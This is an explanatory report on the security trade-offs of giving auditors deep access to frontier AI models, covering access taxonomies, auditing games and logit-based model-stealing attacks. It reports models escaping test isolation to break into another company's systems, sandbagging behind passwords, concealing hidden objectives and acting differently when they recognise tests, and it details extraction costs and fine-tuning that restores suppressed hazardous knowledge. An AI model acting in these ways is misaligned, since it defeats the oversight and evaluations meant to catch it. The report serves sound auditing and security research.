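# Security risks of giving auditors access to frontier AI models

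## What access does an audit need, and who could misuse it?

In an AI audit, people outside the team that built an AI model examine the model or the company that developed it. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it is at most a year behind the best available. Nonprofits such as METR, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and commercial testing firms examine these models for dangerous abilities, deceptive behaviour and weaknesses in their safeguards. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to prevent harmful use.

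A chat window gives an auditor only text. Auditors often also ask for the probability the model gave each word, permission to train it further, the numbers it computes internally, or a version without safeguards. All of these can help someone copy, attack or misuse the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an unresolved dispute in which auditors seek more access and companies resist, citing trade secrets and privacy. How much access an auditor needs depends on what the audit is testing. In the paper's simulated audits, access to a model's internals mattered less than data and computing power for measuring bias between groups, but more for detecting manipulated evidence and lies.

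### How a language model produces a word

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the unfinished sentence "The kettle is on the" into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. Here each word can be a single token. Every token belongs to a fixed vocabulary, which in current models has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries.

The model replaces each token with a list of numbers. The list's length, called the model's hidden dimension, is typically several thousand in a large model. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer recalculates every list using the lists for the tokens before it. These intermediate numbers are called activations. By the upper layers, the list at the final "the" reflects the kettle as well as the word itself.

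In its last step the model multiplies the final list by a large table of numbers with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a raw score for every possible next token, called a logit. To turn logits into probabilities, the software raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. With a vocabulary of only four tokens and invented scores, the arithmetic looks like this:

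| Next token | Logit | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 4.0 | 66.2% | −0.41 |
| table | 3.0 | 24.4% | −1.41 |
| counter | 2.0 | 9.0% | −2.41 |
| moon | −1.0 | 0.4% | −5.41 |

The last column gives the logprob, the natural logarithm of the probability. Each logprob here is the logit minus 4.41, so a full list of logprobs preserves every difference between the logits. The software then picks one token, usually at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the sentence and repeats the process. A chat user sees only "stove" and would have to repeat the question many times to estimate the 66% that a single logprob gives.

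The model's weights are the numbers in the final table and those that each layer uses in its calculations. A large model has many billions of them, and they stay fixed while it answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can change it at will.

Training sets the weights. Suppose the original sentence ended in "counter", to which the model gave a probability of only 9%. The training program turns that low probability into a penalty (2.41, the logprob with its sign reversed) and computes the gradient, which shows how much a small change to each weight would raise or lower the penalty. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The same calculation can be extended to the input to show which changes to a prompt would most affect the output.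 Auditors use these gradients to search for prompts that make a model fail.

Fine-tuning is more training of the same sort, done on a finished model and using far fewer examples. A few hundred sentences about kettles on counters would probably make "counter" more likely than "stove". Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone else can use it to weaken those refusals.

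### Kinds of access

The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and study the outputs. In the kettle example, the auditor gets "stove". Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities in the table above or some of the activations. White-box access covers everything, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. The paper's main argument is that white-box access lets auditors find faults that questioning alone would miss.

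Casper and colleagues also describe a "de facto white-box" arrangement, in which the auditor can run any analysis through an API, the interface through which outsiders send requests to a model on the developer's servers, but cannot copy the weights. Much of the later debate is about whether developers can build such an interface, because it would let auditors study the weights without possessing them. Casper and colleagues concede that withholding the weights is not enough by itself, since an auditor could reconstruct them from some other outputs.

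Outside-the-box access concerns the developer more than the model. It includes documents, source code, training data and the results of internal tests. Brundage and colleagues add board minutes, records of computing use, staff interviews and casual conversations with employees. Some reviews use only this kind of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, was based solely on the company's internal report.

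Researchers define these labels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies fine-tuning on an auditor's own data as grey-box access, and reserves the white-box label for auditors who can also change the loss function that training minimizes. If an audit report describes access only as "grey-box", readers therefore can't tell whether the auditors could fine-tune the model.

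The labels also don't rank access by danger. Developers sometimes give auditors a "helpful-only" model, which answers even harmful requests. An auditor who only exchanges text with this model has black-box access in every taxonomy, but could do more immediate harm with it than with the logprobs of a model that refuses such requests.

### Three proposed levels

The same paper by Charnock and colleagues sorts access into three levels, AL1 to AL3, which cover the model, information about it and the time allowed. Each level includes everything in the one before.

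| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text queries before release; versions saved during training; helpful-only versions; the model's written reasoning; filters that the auditor can switch on and off | Topics included in and excluded from the training data; intended behaviour; standing instructions and tools; the developer's assertions about its own tests; design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
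| AL2 | Adds unfiltered fine-tuning, control over how the software picks tokens, logprobs, and the filters' responses | Adds non-public tool configurations, settings used when the model runs, and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom penalty, and direct access to the filters | Adds detailed contents of datasets, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, safety training data, and rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

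Charnock and colleagues use the levels to interpret the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term. They match AL1 to the code's "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. AL2 does not include raw logits or activations, although the paper's taxonomy classes both as grey-box. AL3 does not list the weights, so it is closer to de facto white-box access than to giving evaluators a copy of the model.

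Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" and unlikely to pose significant security risks, given API access, secure hardware and non-disclosure agreements. They base this judgement on literature and expert discussions, not measurements. It is in slight tension with their own warning that fine-tuning and access to filters would give an evaluator security-critical knowledge of harmful abilities and ways around the safeguards.

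Most audits so far have used access near the bottom of the scale. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning, a set-up guide, and answers to a questionnaire. METR did not list logprobs, fine-tuning or activations among what it received. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, compared with the 20 business days in the code. In September 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) still described testing through an API as typical, although by then METR had also worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

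### What a developer wants to protect

Access to the weights poses the greatest security risk, because someone who has copied them needs no further access from the developer, and the developer cannot delete the copy by closing an account or suing.

The architecture (the number of layers, the hidden dimension and how the parts fit together) is worth less, though knowing it could save a competitor some experiments. Logprobs can reveal part of it. Training data are expensive to collect and clean, and may contain personal information. A model's abilities are a separate asset from its weights, because a competitor can acquire similar abilities without stealing the weights, by training its own model on the better model's outputs (distillation). Safeguards lose some of their value once attackers learn a filter's threshold or which prompts get past it. Unpublished plans, such as coming products,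 research results and computing budgets, are mainly at risk when auditors work in the developer's offices and may learn of them by accident.

Brundage and colleagues also include internal tools, security documentation and some model outputs. The law may restrict who can see certain outputs, such as those on nuclear technology.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping safety-relevant information private: some could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. These reasons should not carry equal weight in an argument about audits. Leaking a model's hidden dimension (the width of its internal layers) slightly reduces the developer's lead, while leaking a working method for bypassing a biological-weapons filter endangers people who have no stake in the company. Stolen weights do both kinds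 of damage, so a developer that cites "security" to refuse a request should be able to name the asset at risk and who would be harmed if it were leaked or stolen.

### Four routes to harm

A dishonest auditor is the most obvious threat. Charnock and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who uses a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack. A dishonest auditor could also sell what they learn to a competitor. Developers can vet auditors, write penalties into contracts, divide the work so that nobody has access to everything, and keep the most valuable material on their own servers. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators are unlikely to leak information, deliberately or accidentally, but they give no figures.

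Honest auditors can also cause harm by accident. An intruder might break into a laptop that holds test results, or use a password that still works months after the project ends. A researcher who examines two companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the other. Contracts help less here because they don't bind intruders. More direct safeguards include accounts that expire, permissions limited to the task, logs of who opened what, and rules on what auditors may take off-site.

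A stranger with an ordinary customer account can misuse a model without going through an auditor. The developer has not vetted this person, may not know their real name, and cannot be sure that ten accounts belong to ten people. Tighter rules for auditors do not reduce this risk, but the developer can change what the API returns, limit the number of requests, or look for suspicious patterns of use.

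The model may also cause harm during a test without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models under internal cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls that should have isolated them from the internet and broke into another company's systems. Non-disclosure agreements do not protect against this. The defence is a sealed test environment, but human error can leave it open. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic with a model*, Anthropic traced incidents of its own to a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator that left test systems connected to the internet.

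### Public features and vetted access

Most published attacks use features that a developer offers, or once offered, to any customer. Most disputes about audits concern access for a small number of vetted people, so evidence about one kind of access does not apply directly to the other.

Some of the access that auditors want has already been sold to ordinary customers. Casper and colleagues mention an OpenAI service that let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5. Refusing an auditor something that any customer can buy protects very little, so the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, recommends that evaluators get fine-tuning access wherever users have it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company by default gives assessors models that are intended for the public or ready for production. It grants deeper access, such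 as to helpful-only models, when an evaluation requires it, under non-disclosure agreements and strict security measures.

Those agreements also affect what the public can learn. Researchers who attack a public API can generally publish what they obtained and what it cost. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require the company's approval before an assessor publishes. A leak or near miss under such terms might never become public, so the scarcity of published cases is weak evidence of how often vetted access goes wrong.

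Even if an attack justifies removing logprobs from every customer's account, it does not by itself justify withholding them from five named auditors whose sessions the developer records. But those auditors may be working with an unreleased model that refuses no requests, and an intruder who stole one of their passwords could gain access that no customer account offers.

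## What do auditors find with deeper access that they would otherwise miss?

Deeper access is worth its risks only if it lets auditors find faults they would miss through an ordinary account. Researchers argued about this mostly in principle until 2025. Since then, several groups have measured the difference, usually by planting a fault in a model and counting how often auditors with different levels of access find it.

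### The 2024 argument

When Casper and colleagues published their case against black-box audits, outsiders were, as far as the public knew, examining the leading proprietary models only by querying them and reading a few documents. In 2021, while lobbying on the European Union's draft AI law, Google had claimed that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, such as checking inputs and outputs.

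Casper and colleagues disagreed for several reasons. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. Their guesses tend to miss rare failures such as backdoors, where a particular phrase triggers behaviour that does not otherwise appear. Auditors who see only the final answer also can't tell whether the model or a separate filter refused a request. And a developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

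White-box access lets an auditor use gradients to search for failures with less trial and error. Activations give some indication of what information the model has, even when its output leaves that information out. Fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that the model does not normally display. Training data and documents help auditors choose their tests and trace a fault to its cause.

Casper and colleagues reviewed techniques that other researchers had developed, mostly on models with public weights. They did not run the same audit both with and without deep access, so they could show what each level of access permits but not how many more faults an auditor would find with deep access.

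### Access compared with data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues made that comparison in November 2026 with three simulated audits. The auditor in each was a probe, a small neural network that takes in the information available to the auditor and produces a verdict. They first gave the probe only the model's output, then added scores or word probabilities, and then added the activations of hidden layers one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. They also varied the number of queries and the size of the probe, which represented the auditor's computing power, and ran every combination 64 times.

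| Question for the auditor | Models examined | Queries | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Did the developer report the model's real answer? | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Is the model's reply a lie? | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | 1,200 to 30,000 |

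Deeper access hardly improved estimates of the fairness gap. It reduced the average error by 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger probes. This makes sense because the fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and an auditor can estimate averages by sending more queries.

Bias in a language model may be harder to find with black-box tests. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's activations and measures how its predictions change. The method often indicated substantial bias where the usual black-box test showed little, and a different black-box test then confirmed that the risk was real. The fairness result for small classifiers probably doesn't carry over to every kind of bias, because those classifiers had only five inputs, which the researchers could sample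 thoroughly, and nobody can sample the possible prompts to a language model that well.

In the second audit, a dishonest developer responds to the auditor's query with the model's answer to a different input, chosen to look plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen falsified answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

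Probes given only the model's prediction scored about 0.50, however many queries they had. Adding the logit raised the score by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. Even with all of these, the average was only about 0.7, although that average includes auditors with a single query per model. This matters for any audit through an API because the auditor depends on the developer to pass on genuine answers, and a developer that shares only the answers removes one way of checking them.

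### Detecting lies

In the third audit's transcripts, hidden instructions tell a language model either to be truthful or to deceive, and a user then asks it whether a statement is true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

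With 3,000 transcripts, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.90 without access to hidden layers and 0.98 with access to one. With one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts, they still reached 0.92. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The gain depended on the model. From the reply text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, the only one where deeper layers kept helping.

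To keep the probes small, Goyal and colleagues gave them a summary of the layer's activations, averaged over all the tokens in the reply and compressed to 256 numbers. A developer might therefore be able to give auditors most of the benefit by computing such a summary itself and sharing only that, though the experiment did not test how much the summary would reveal about the model.

The probes did much worse on unfamiliar lies. With full access and all the data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on others. In one new setting, where a model facing a harmful request picks a different answer from the one it would normally give, the scores fell to 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than chance. Access to hidden layers lowered the scores in that setting, and the probes did best with word probabilities. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had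 partly learned to recognise an instruction to deceive, which the new lies lacked.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points to a similar weakness. It compares eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception and finds that they differ most in their training data. An auditor who obtains activations but has only one kind of known lie to train on gets a much less reliable probe than the score of 0.98 suggests.

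### Searching for a hidden objective

Auditors can use a lie detector to check a question they have already thought of. In many audits, though, nobody knows what the fault is. Researchers imitate this situation with auditing games, in which one team hides something in a model and others try to find it.

In the best-known auditing game, from 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the program that scores its answers during training, and to hide this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams auditing the model found the hidden objective. Those three teams could use the model's weights and training data, while the fourth had only API access and no training data.

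The losing team lacked both weights and data, so its defeat does not show which of them mattered. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to samples of the training data. If that is right, much of the advantage came from outside-the-box access, which a developer can grant without exposing the weights. Sharing training data does carry its own privacy and commercial risks.

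Anthropic researchers later had AI agents replay the game many times, which human teams cannot do once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of runs, while a system that pooled many agents' findings succeeded 42% of the time. A search tool for the training data and tools for interpreting activations were both key to finding it. The researchers had developed the agents on the same game, so the agents may succeed less often on other models. Anthropic has since released an open copy of the test model and says that methods from the game informed its later audits of real products.

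AuditBench extends the idea to 56 models with 14 different planted behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a secret preference for Russia's interests. None of the models readily admits to its behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI agent ordinary chat access, plus one extra tool in most configurations, and allowed it ten guesses about each model.

| Tools | Access needed | Success rate |
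|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Chat, with a second AI writing varied openings for the model's replies | Black-box, with control over how a reply begins | 51.6% |
| Chat, with a second AI writing varied plain text for the model to continue | Black-box, outside the usual chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat, with activations altered to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The best tools required control over the format in which text enters the model, which a chat window does not offer. They also required many queries, but they exposed nothing of the model's internals. When the agent had to write its own inputs for the same features, it did no better than with chat alone.

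White-box tools helped with only some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models where researchers had planted a behaviour through documents describing it and used the weaker of two methods to train the model not to confess. With the stronger method, the tools lowered the rate by about 3.5 percentage points. One planted behaviour was a bias against AI regulation. On one model, auditors found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a white-box tool that breaks activations into readable features, and 15 with a black-box tool.

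These results depend on how the AI agent used the tools as well as on the tools themselves. Agents often misread useful output or pursued false leads, such as misdeeds that the "honest" version of the model confessed to but had never been trained to commit. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one might learn more from the activations. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than faults that arise by accident in ordinary training.

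*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports similar results for poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful examples into the training data. Its method identifies the poisoned task by comparing the fine-tuned model's word probabilities with those of the original. In tests on 108 poisoned models and 141 candidate tasks, it found more of the poisoned tasks than two methods that compared the internal states of the same pairs of models. Comparing internal states worked very well only when the auditor also had clean fine-tuned models, which a real auditor would rarely have. The paper calls its method black-box, though Casper and colleagues would class it as grey-box. It would not work if the developer withheld word probabilities.

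### Suppressed and concealed abilities

The case for deeper access is stronger when a model has an ability that it does not show. Developers sometimes use "unlearning", further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning had removed the knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, a small model with public weights, and produced 65 versions with hazardous biology knowledge suppressed to varying degrees. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which means changing the weights or activations.

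The original model answered 70% of the multiple-choice biology questions correctly. The most successful unlearning method lowered this to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised the score to only 28%, so a black-box auditor would probably have reported that the knowledge was gone. Tampering with the model itself brought the score back to 66%. The fine-tuning attacks took no more than 16 training steps. The one unlearning method that mostly withstood them left the model barely able to write fluently.

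Anyone who steals the weights, or can fine-tune the model through an API, could do the same. Fine-tuning is indirectly relevant to a model that customers can only question, because auditors can use it to estimate how bad a prompt attack that nobody has invented yet might be. On 64 of the 65 models, fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. On 60 of the 65, it recovered at least as much as separate attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept from most of the research team.

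The estimate is deliberately cautious and can overstate the danger from ordinary customers, who may never find a prompt that works as well. Che and colleagues also worked with one family of small models, so the figures may not hold for frontier systems. *TamperBench* (2026) has since combined tampering attacks and defences in one standard toolkit, which should make results on different models easier to compare.

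A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game about this that the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic staged. One team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

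The auditors first spent 160 person-hours working with transcripts, prompts and probes that read activations, and they classified one of the five models correctly. A summary of the game, *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, reports that they were more than 90% confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging, and that they recommended one of the real sandbaggers as the only model fit to deploy. The probes had correctly raised suspicion about one sandbagger, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the auditors did not know which signals to trust.

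In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Training on a single correct example from the test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly, because the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce false alarms as well as missed dangers, but in this game training access was more useful for measuring what a model could do than for proving that it had been hiding that ability.

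For an audit of dangerous abilities, measuring the ability may be enough. If a few training examples turn a model that fails a bioweapons test into one that passes, the developer should plan for the higher score, regardless of why the first was lower. Taylor and colleagues caution that models that hide abilities behind a password may reveal them more easily than a model that sandbags for its own reasons. Even so, fine-tuning has the clearest record of any form of deeper access in these experiments, repeatedly exposing abilities that prompting had missed.

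### Models that recognise a test

All black-box tests rely on the assumption that a model behaves during the test much as it will afterwards. Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deception, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that this assumption is failing. Apollo calls the problem evaluation awareness, meaning that a model distinguishes tests from real use and adapts its behaviour. A deceptive model with this ability could look harmless in every test. Apollo wants evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness is always present and affects every black-box result.

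Its main behavioural evidence comes from a joint project with OpenAI on the model o3. When researchers deleted passages in which o3 reasoned that it might be in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. For this experiment, the researchers had to be able to edit the model's written reasoning, which standard black-box access does not allow, but they did not need access to its activations.

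The argument for giving auditors access to activations is that a model may recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. In Anthropic's examination of its model Claude Mythos Preview, the written reasoning mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, while tools that interpret activations indicated awareness of being tested in 6.5%. Anthropic also suppressed the internal signals associated with this awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

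*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in most of the 11 smaller models it covers. In one model with about a billion parameters, a probe distinguished tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.873, but the model itself, when asked to tell them apart, was right 50.8% of the time, close to chance. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) concludes that once a model can recognise tests, a lack of observed failures is no longer strong evidence of safety.

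Apollo is right that a clean black-box result now means less, but it goes too far in treating all such results as suspect, because many faults are not hidden. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic researcher received about 2,100 test conversations with each of five models, three of which had learned to sabotage the company's work. Within two hours he correctly identified which models were saboteurs by reading their outputs and actions, including some of their written reasoning. An automated auditor working alone had flagged only one of the three, so in this case a human reader added more than access to activations might have. However, Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and did not test models that recognise when they are being evaluated.

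The diminishing returns that Goyal and colleagues found do not refute Apollo either. Their models lied because they were told to, not because they had noticed a test, and the first hidden layer did add a great deal. The poor results on unfamiliar lies are a more serious problem. Auditors have few confirmed examples of a frontier model silently recognising a test, so they have to train their probes on other examples without knowing how well the probes will carry over. The 6.5% figure for Mythos Preview therefore comes from probes of uncertain accuracy. Anthropic's suppression experiment is better evidence, because changing the signal changed the model's behaviour.

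Apollo asks for activations, raw written reasoning, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards. It also asks developers that can suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested to offer outside evaluators an equivalent function. A developer could run this function on its own servers and return only text, which would reveal far less than sharing activations. The auditor would then have to rely on the developer to suppress the awareness and return the model's real answers, and would need another way to check that it had done both.

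## How much of a model do logits and logprobs reveal?

Logits and word probabilities are easy for a developer to provide, and they helped auditors in several of the experiments above. But they also contain information about the model that its text output does not, including the width of its internal layers and, in some tests, the exact wording of a hidden prompt.

### Why scores carry structure

In its last step, the model uses an output table with one row for each token. The length of each row equals the model's hidden dimension. To get a token's logit, the software multiplies each number in the token's row by the matching number in the model's final hidden state, which is a list of the same length, and adds up the results.

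Suppose a tiny model has a hidden dimension of two, and its final list for "The kettle is on the" is (2, 1). The following invented rows produce the same logits as in the earlier example:

| Token | Row in the output table | Calculation | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| stove | (2, 0) | 2×2 + 0×1 | 4 |
| table | (1, 1) | 1×2 + 1×1 | 3 |
| counter | (0, 2) | 0×2 + 2×1 | 2 |
| moon | (−1, 1) | −1×2 + 1×1 | −1 |

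The score for "table" is the average of the scores for "stove" and "counter", and the score for "moon" is half the "counter" score minus half the "stove" score. Another sentence, with the final list (1, 3), would give scores of 2 for "stove", 4 for "table", 6 for "counter" and 2 for "moon", and both relations would still hold. The relations depend only on the rows, which are the same for every prompt. The four scores therefore contain only two independent numbers.

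The same is true of large models. If W is the output table, with V rows (one per token) and d columns (the hidden dimension), and x is the final list, then the logits are z = Wx. Every z is a combination of the d columns of W, so all the model's logit lists lie in a d-dimensional space inside the V-dimensional one. Mathematicians call this structure low-rank. In LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with public weights, V is 32,000 and d is 4,096, so 4,096 numbers determine each list of 32,000 scores.

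Logprobs preserve the differences between logits, so they also preserve nearly all of this structure. A collection of complete scores therefore contains information about the hidden dimension, which is the number of independent scores, and the output table, which sets the relations between tokens. Developers usually keep both secret.

### The 2024 extraction

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed that a paying customer could obtain both from a commercial model. The customer needed only an ordinary account with an API that returned logprobs for the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Several companies offered this at the time.

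They first tested the idea on six models with public weights, where they could check the answers. They found the hidden dimension to within one for five of them, including LLaMA 65B, whose hidden dimension is 8,192. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

With OpenAI's permission, they then attacked five of its commercial models:

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the output layer |
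|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1, under 2 million queries | $4, under 20 million queries |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2, under 4 million queries | $12, under 40 million queries |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2, under 4 million queries | Not attempted; estimated at $12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Found but not published | $200, under 40 million queries | Not attempted; estimated at $2,000 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (version 1106) | Found but not published | $800, under 40 million queries | Not attempted; estimated at $8,000 |

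OpenAI confirmed that the researchers had all five hidden dimensions exactly right, and asked them not to publish the two for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Recovering the output layers of Ada and Babbage cost $16 in total. The typical (root-mean-square) error per weight was 0.0005 for Ada and 0.0007 for Babbage. In the tests on public models, a table of random numbers had an error of about 0.02. The researchers did not recover the other three output layers because they wanted to keep those weights secure.

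Carlini and colleagues estimated that extracting the full output layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000 for the Instruct version and about $8,000 for version 1106. People often quote only the lower figure, but even the higher one would be a small sum for a competitor.

The researchers told every provider they knew to be vulnerable and deleted what they had taken from OpenAI's models. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues had discovered the same weakness independently, so keeping quiet would probably not have hidden it from attackers for long.

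### What share of the model this is

The size of the output table is the vocabulary size multiplied by the hidden dimension. For LLaMA 7B, that is 32,000 × 4,096, or about 131 million numbers, roughly 2% of the model. For LLaMA 65B, it is 32,000 × 8,192, or about 262 million numbers, which is 0.4% of the model.

The share falls as models get larger because the table grows in proportion to the hidden dimension, while each inner layer grows roughly with the square of that dimension, and larger models also have more layers. Ada and Babbage are small, so the recovered layer was probably a larger part of them than it would be of any current frontier model.

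Even this share slightly overstates what an outsider learns. In the kettle example, swapping the two numbers in every row and in the final list would leave all the scores unchanged, so nobody could tell from the scores which version the developer uses. In a full-sized model, many changes besides swaps would also leave the scores unchanged. The method of Carlini and colleagues therefore recovers the table only up to an unknown d × d grid of numbers, and they calculated their errors after correcting for it. For LLaMA 7B, that grid would have about 17 million entries, equal to 13% of the output table.

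The output layer is also of little use by itself, because nobody can run a model without its other layers. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer, but thought it might help later attacks. The hidden dimension is probably more informative to a competitor, because wider models usually have more parameters.

A model's hidden dimension may also be harder to conceal than its weights. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, added random noise to the logits of a toy model with a hidden dimension of 64. Khilar could still recover the correct dimension when the noise was as large as the logits, but the error in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise.

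A model's outputs are a more obvious target than its output layer for someone who wants to copy its abilities. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes a campaign that targeted the models' private reasoning, which could help train a rival model directly.

### Attempts to go further

As of early December 2026, no public work has recovered all the weights of a production language model from its scores. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers below the last one. The relations in the kettle example are simple sums because the last step is a multiplication. The layers below also apply non-linear functions, which don't preserve such relations.

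Khilar argues that a better technique would not reveal a model's inner weights, because many different sets of them can produce identical outputs. In a second toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one part of a lower layer could change without affecting any score. Adding two neurons that cancelled each other out also left the scores unchanged.

This protects a model less than it seems to. A thief doesn't need the developer's exact weights, since any others that produce the same outputs would work just as well, and the weights Khilar found to be unrecoverable have no effect on the output. There are so many of them because the toy model's inputs varied in only 8 of 64 possible directions. A real model receives far more varied text, so more of its weights would probably affect the output. Khilar leaves a proof for realistic models as an open problem.

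Researchers have recovered larger parts of artificial models. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (January 2026) is a theoretical study of how to recover attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. It describes its setting as simplified and the work as having no immediate implications.

The most complete result for a single layer is in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 2026), dated 3 December. The attack recovered the working parameters of an entire block, the unit that a language model repeats dozens of times. On the largest block tested, which had about 1.05 million parameters, it used between 0.26 and 0.47 queries per parameter. The copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most 0.8% in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and by far less in more precise formats.

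The attacker in these experiments had several advantages that an API customer lacks. The attacker knew the block's architecture, could feed it any numbers, and saw its output directly. A customer can send only text and sees the result only after it has passed through every layer and the output table. The block was also synthetic, and LLaMA 7B has more than 6,000 times as many parameters. An auditor who could edit and read activations would be closer to the attacker's position than one who had only logprobs.

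Zheng and colleagues also describe a November 2026 attack by Lin and colleagues that recovers small synthetic models with several layers. The attack requires the final internal state at every position in the text, which commercial APIs don't return, and the experiments used far more precise arithmetic than production models do. Researchers have gone from single attention heads to small multilayer models within a year, so the present limit may not last. Generative AI contributed substantially to Zheng and colleagues' paper and could speed up further attempts.

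### Copying behaviour from full probabilities

A thief could also build a different model that gives the same answers, without recovering the weights. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the number of queries and the computing time needed to do this grow as a fixed power of quantities such as the length of the text and the size of the vocabulary, rather than exponentially.

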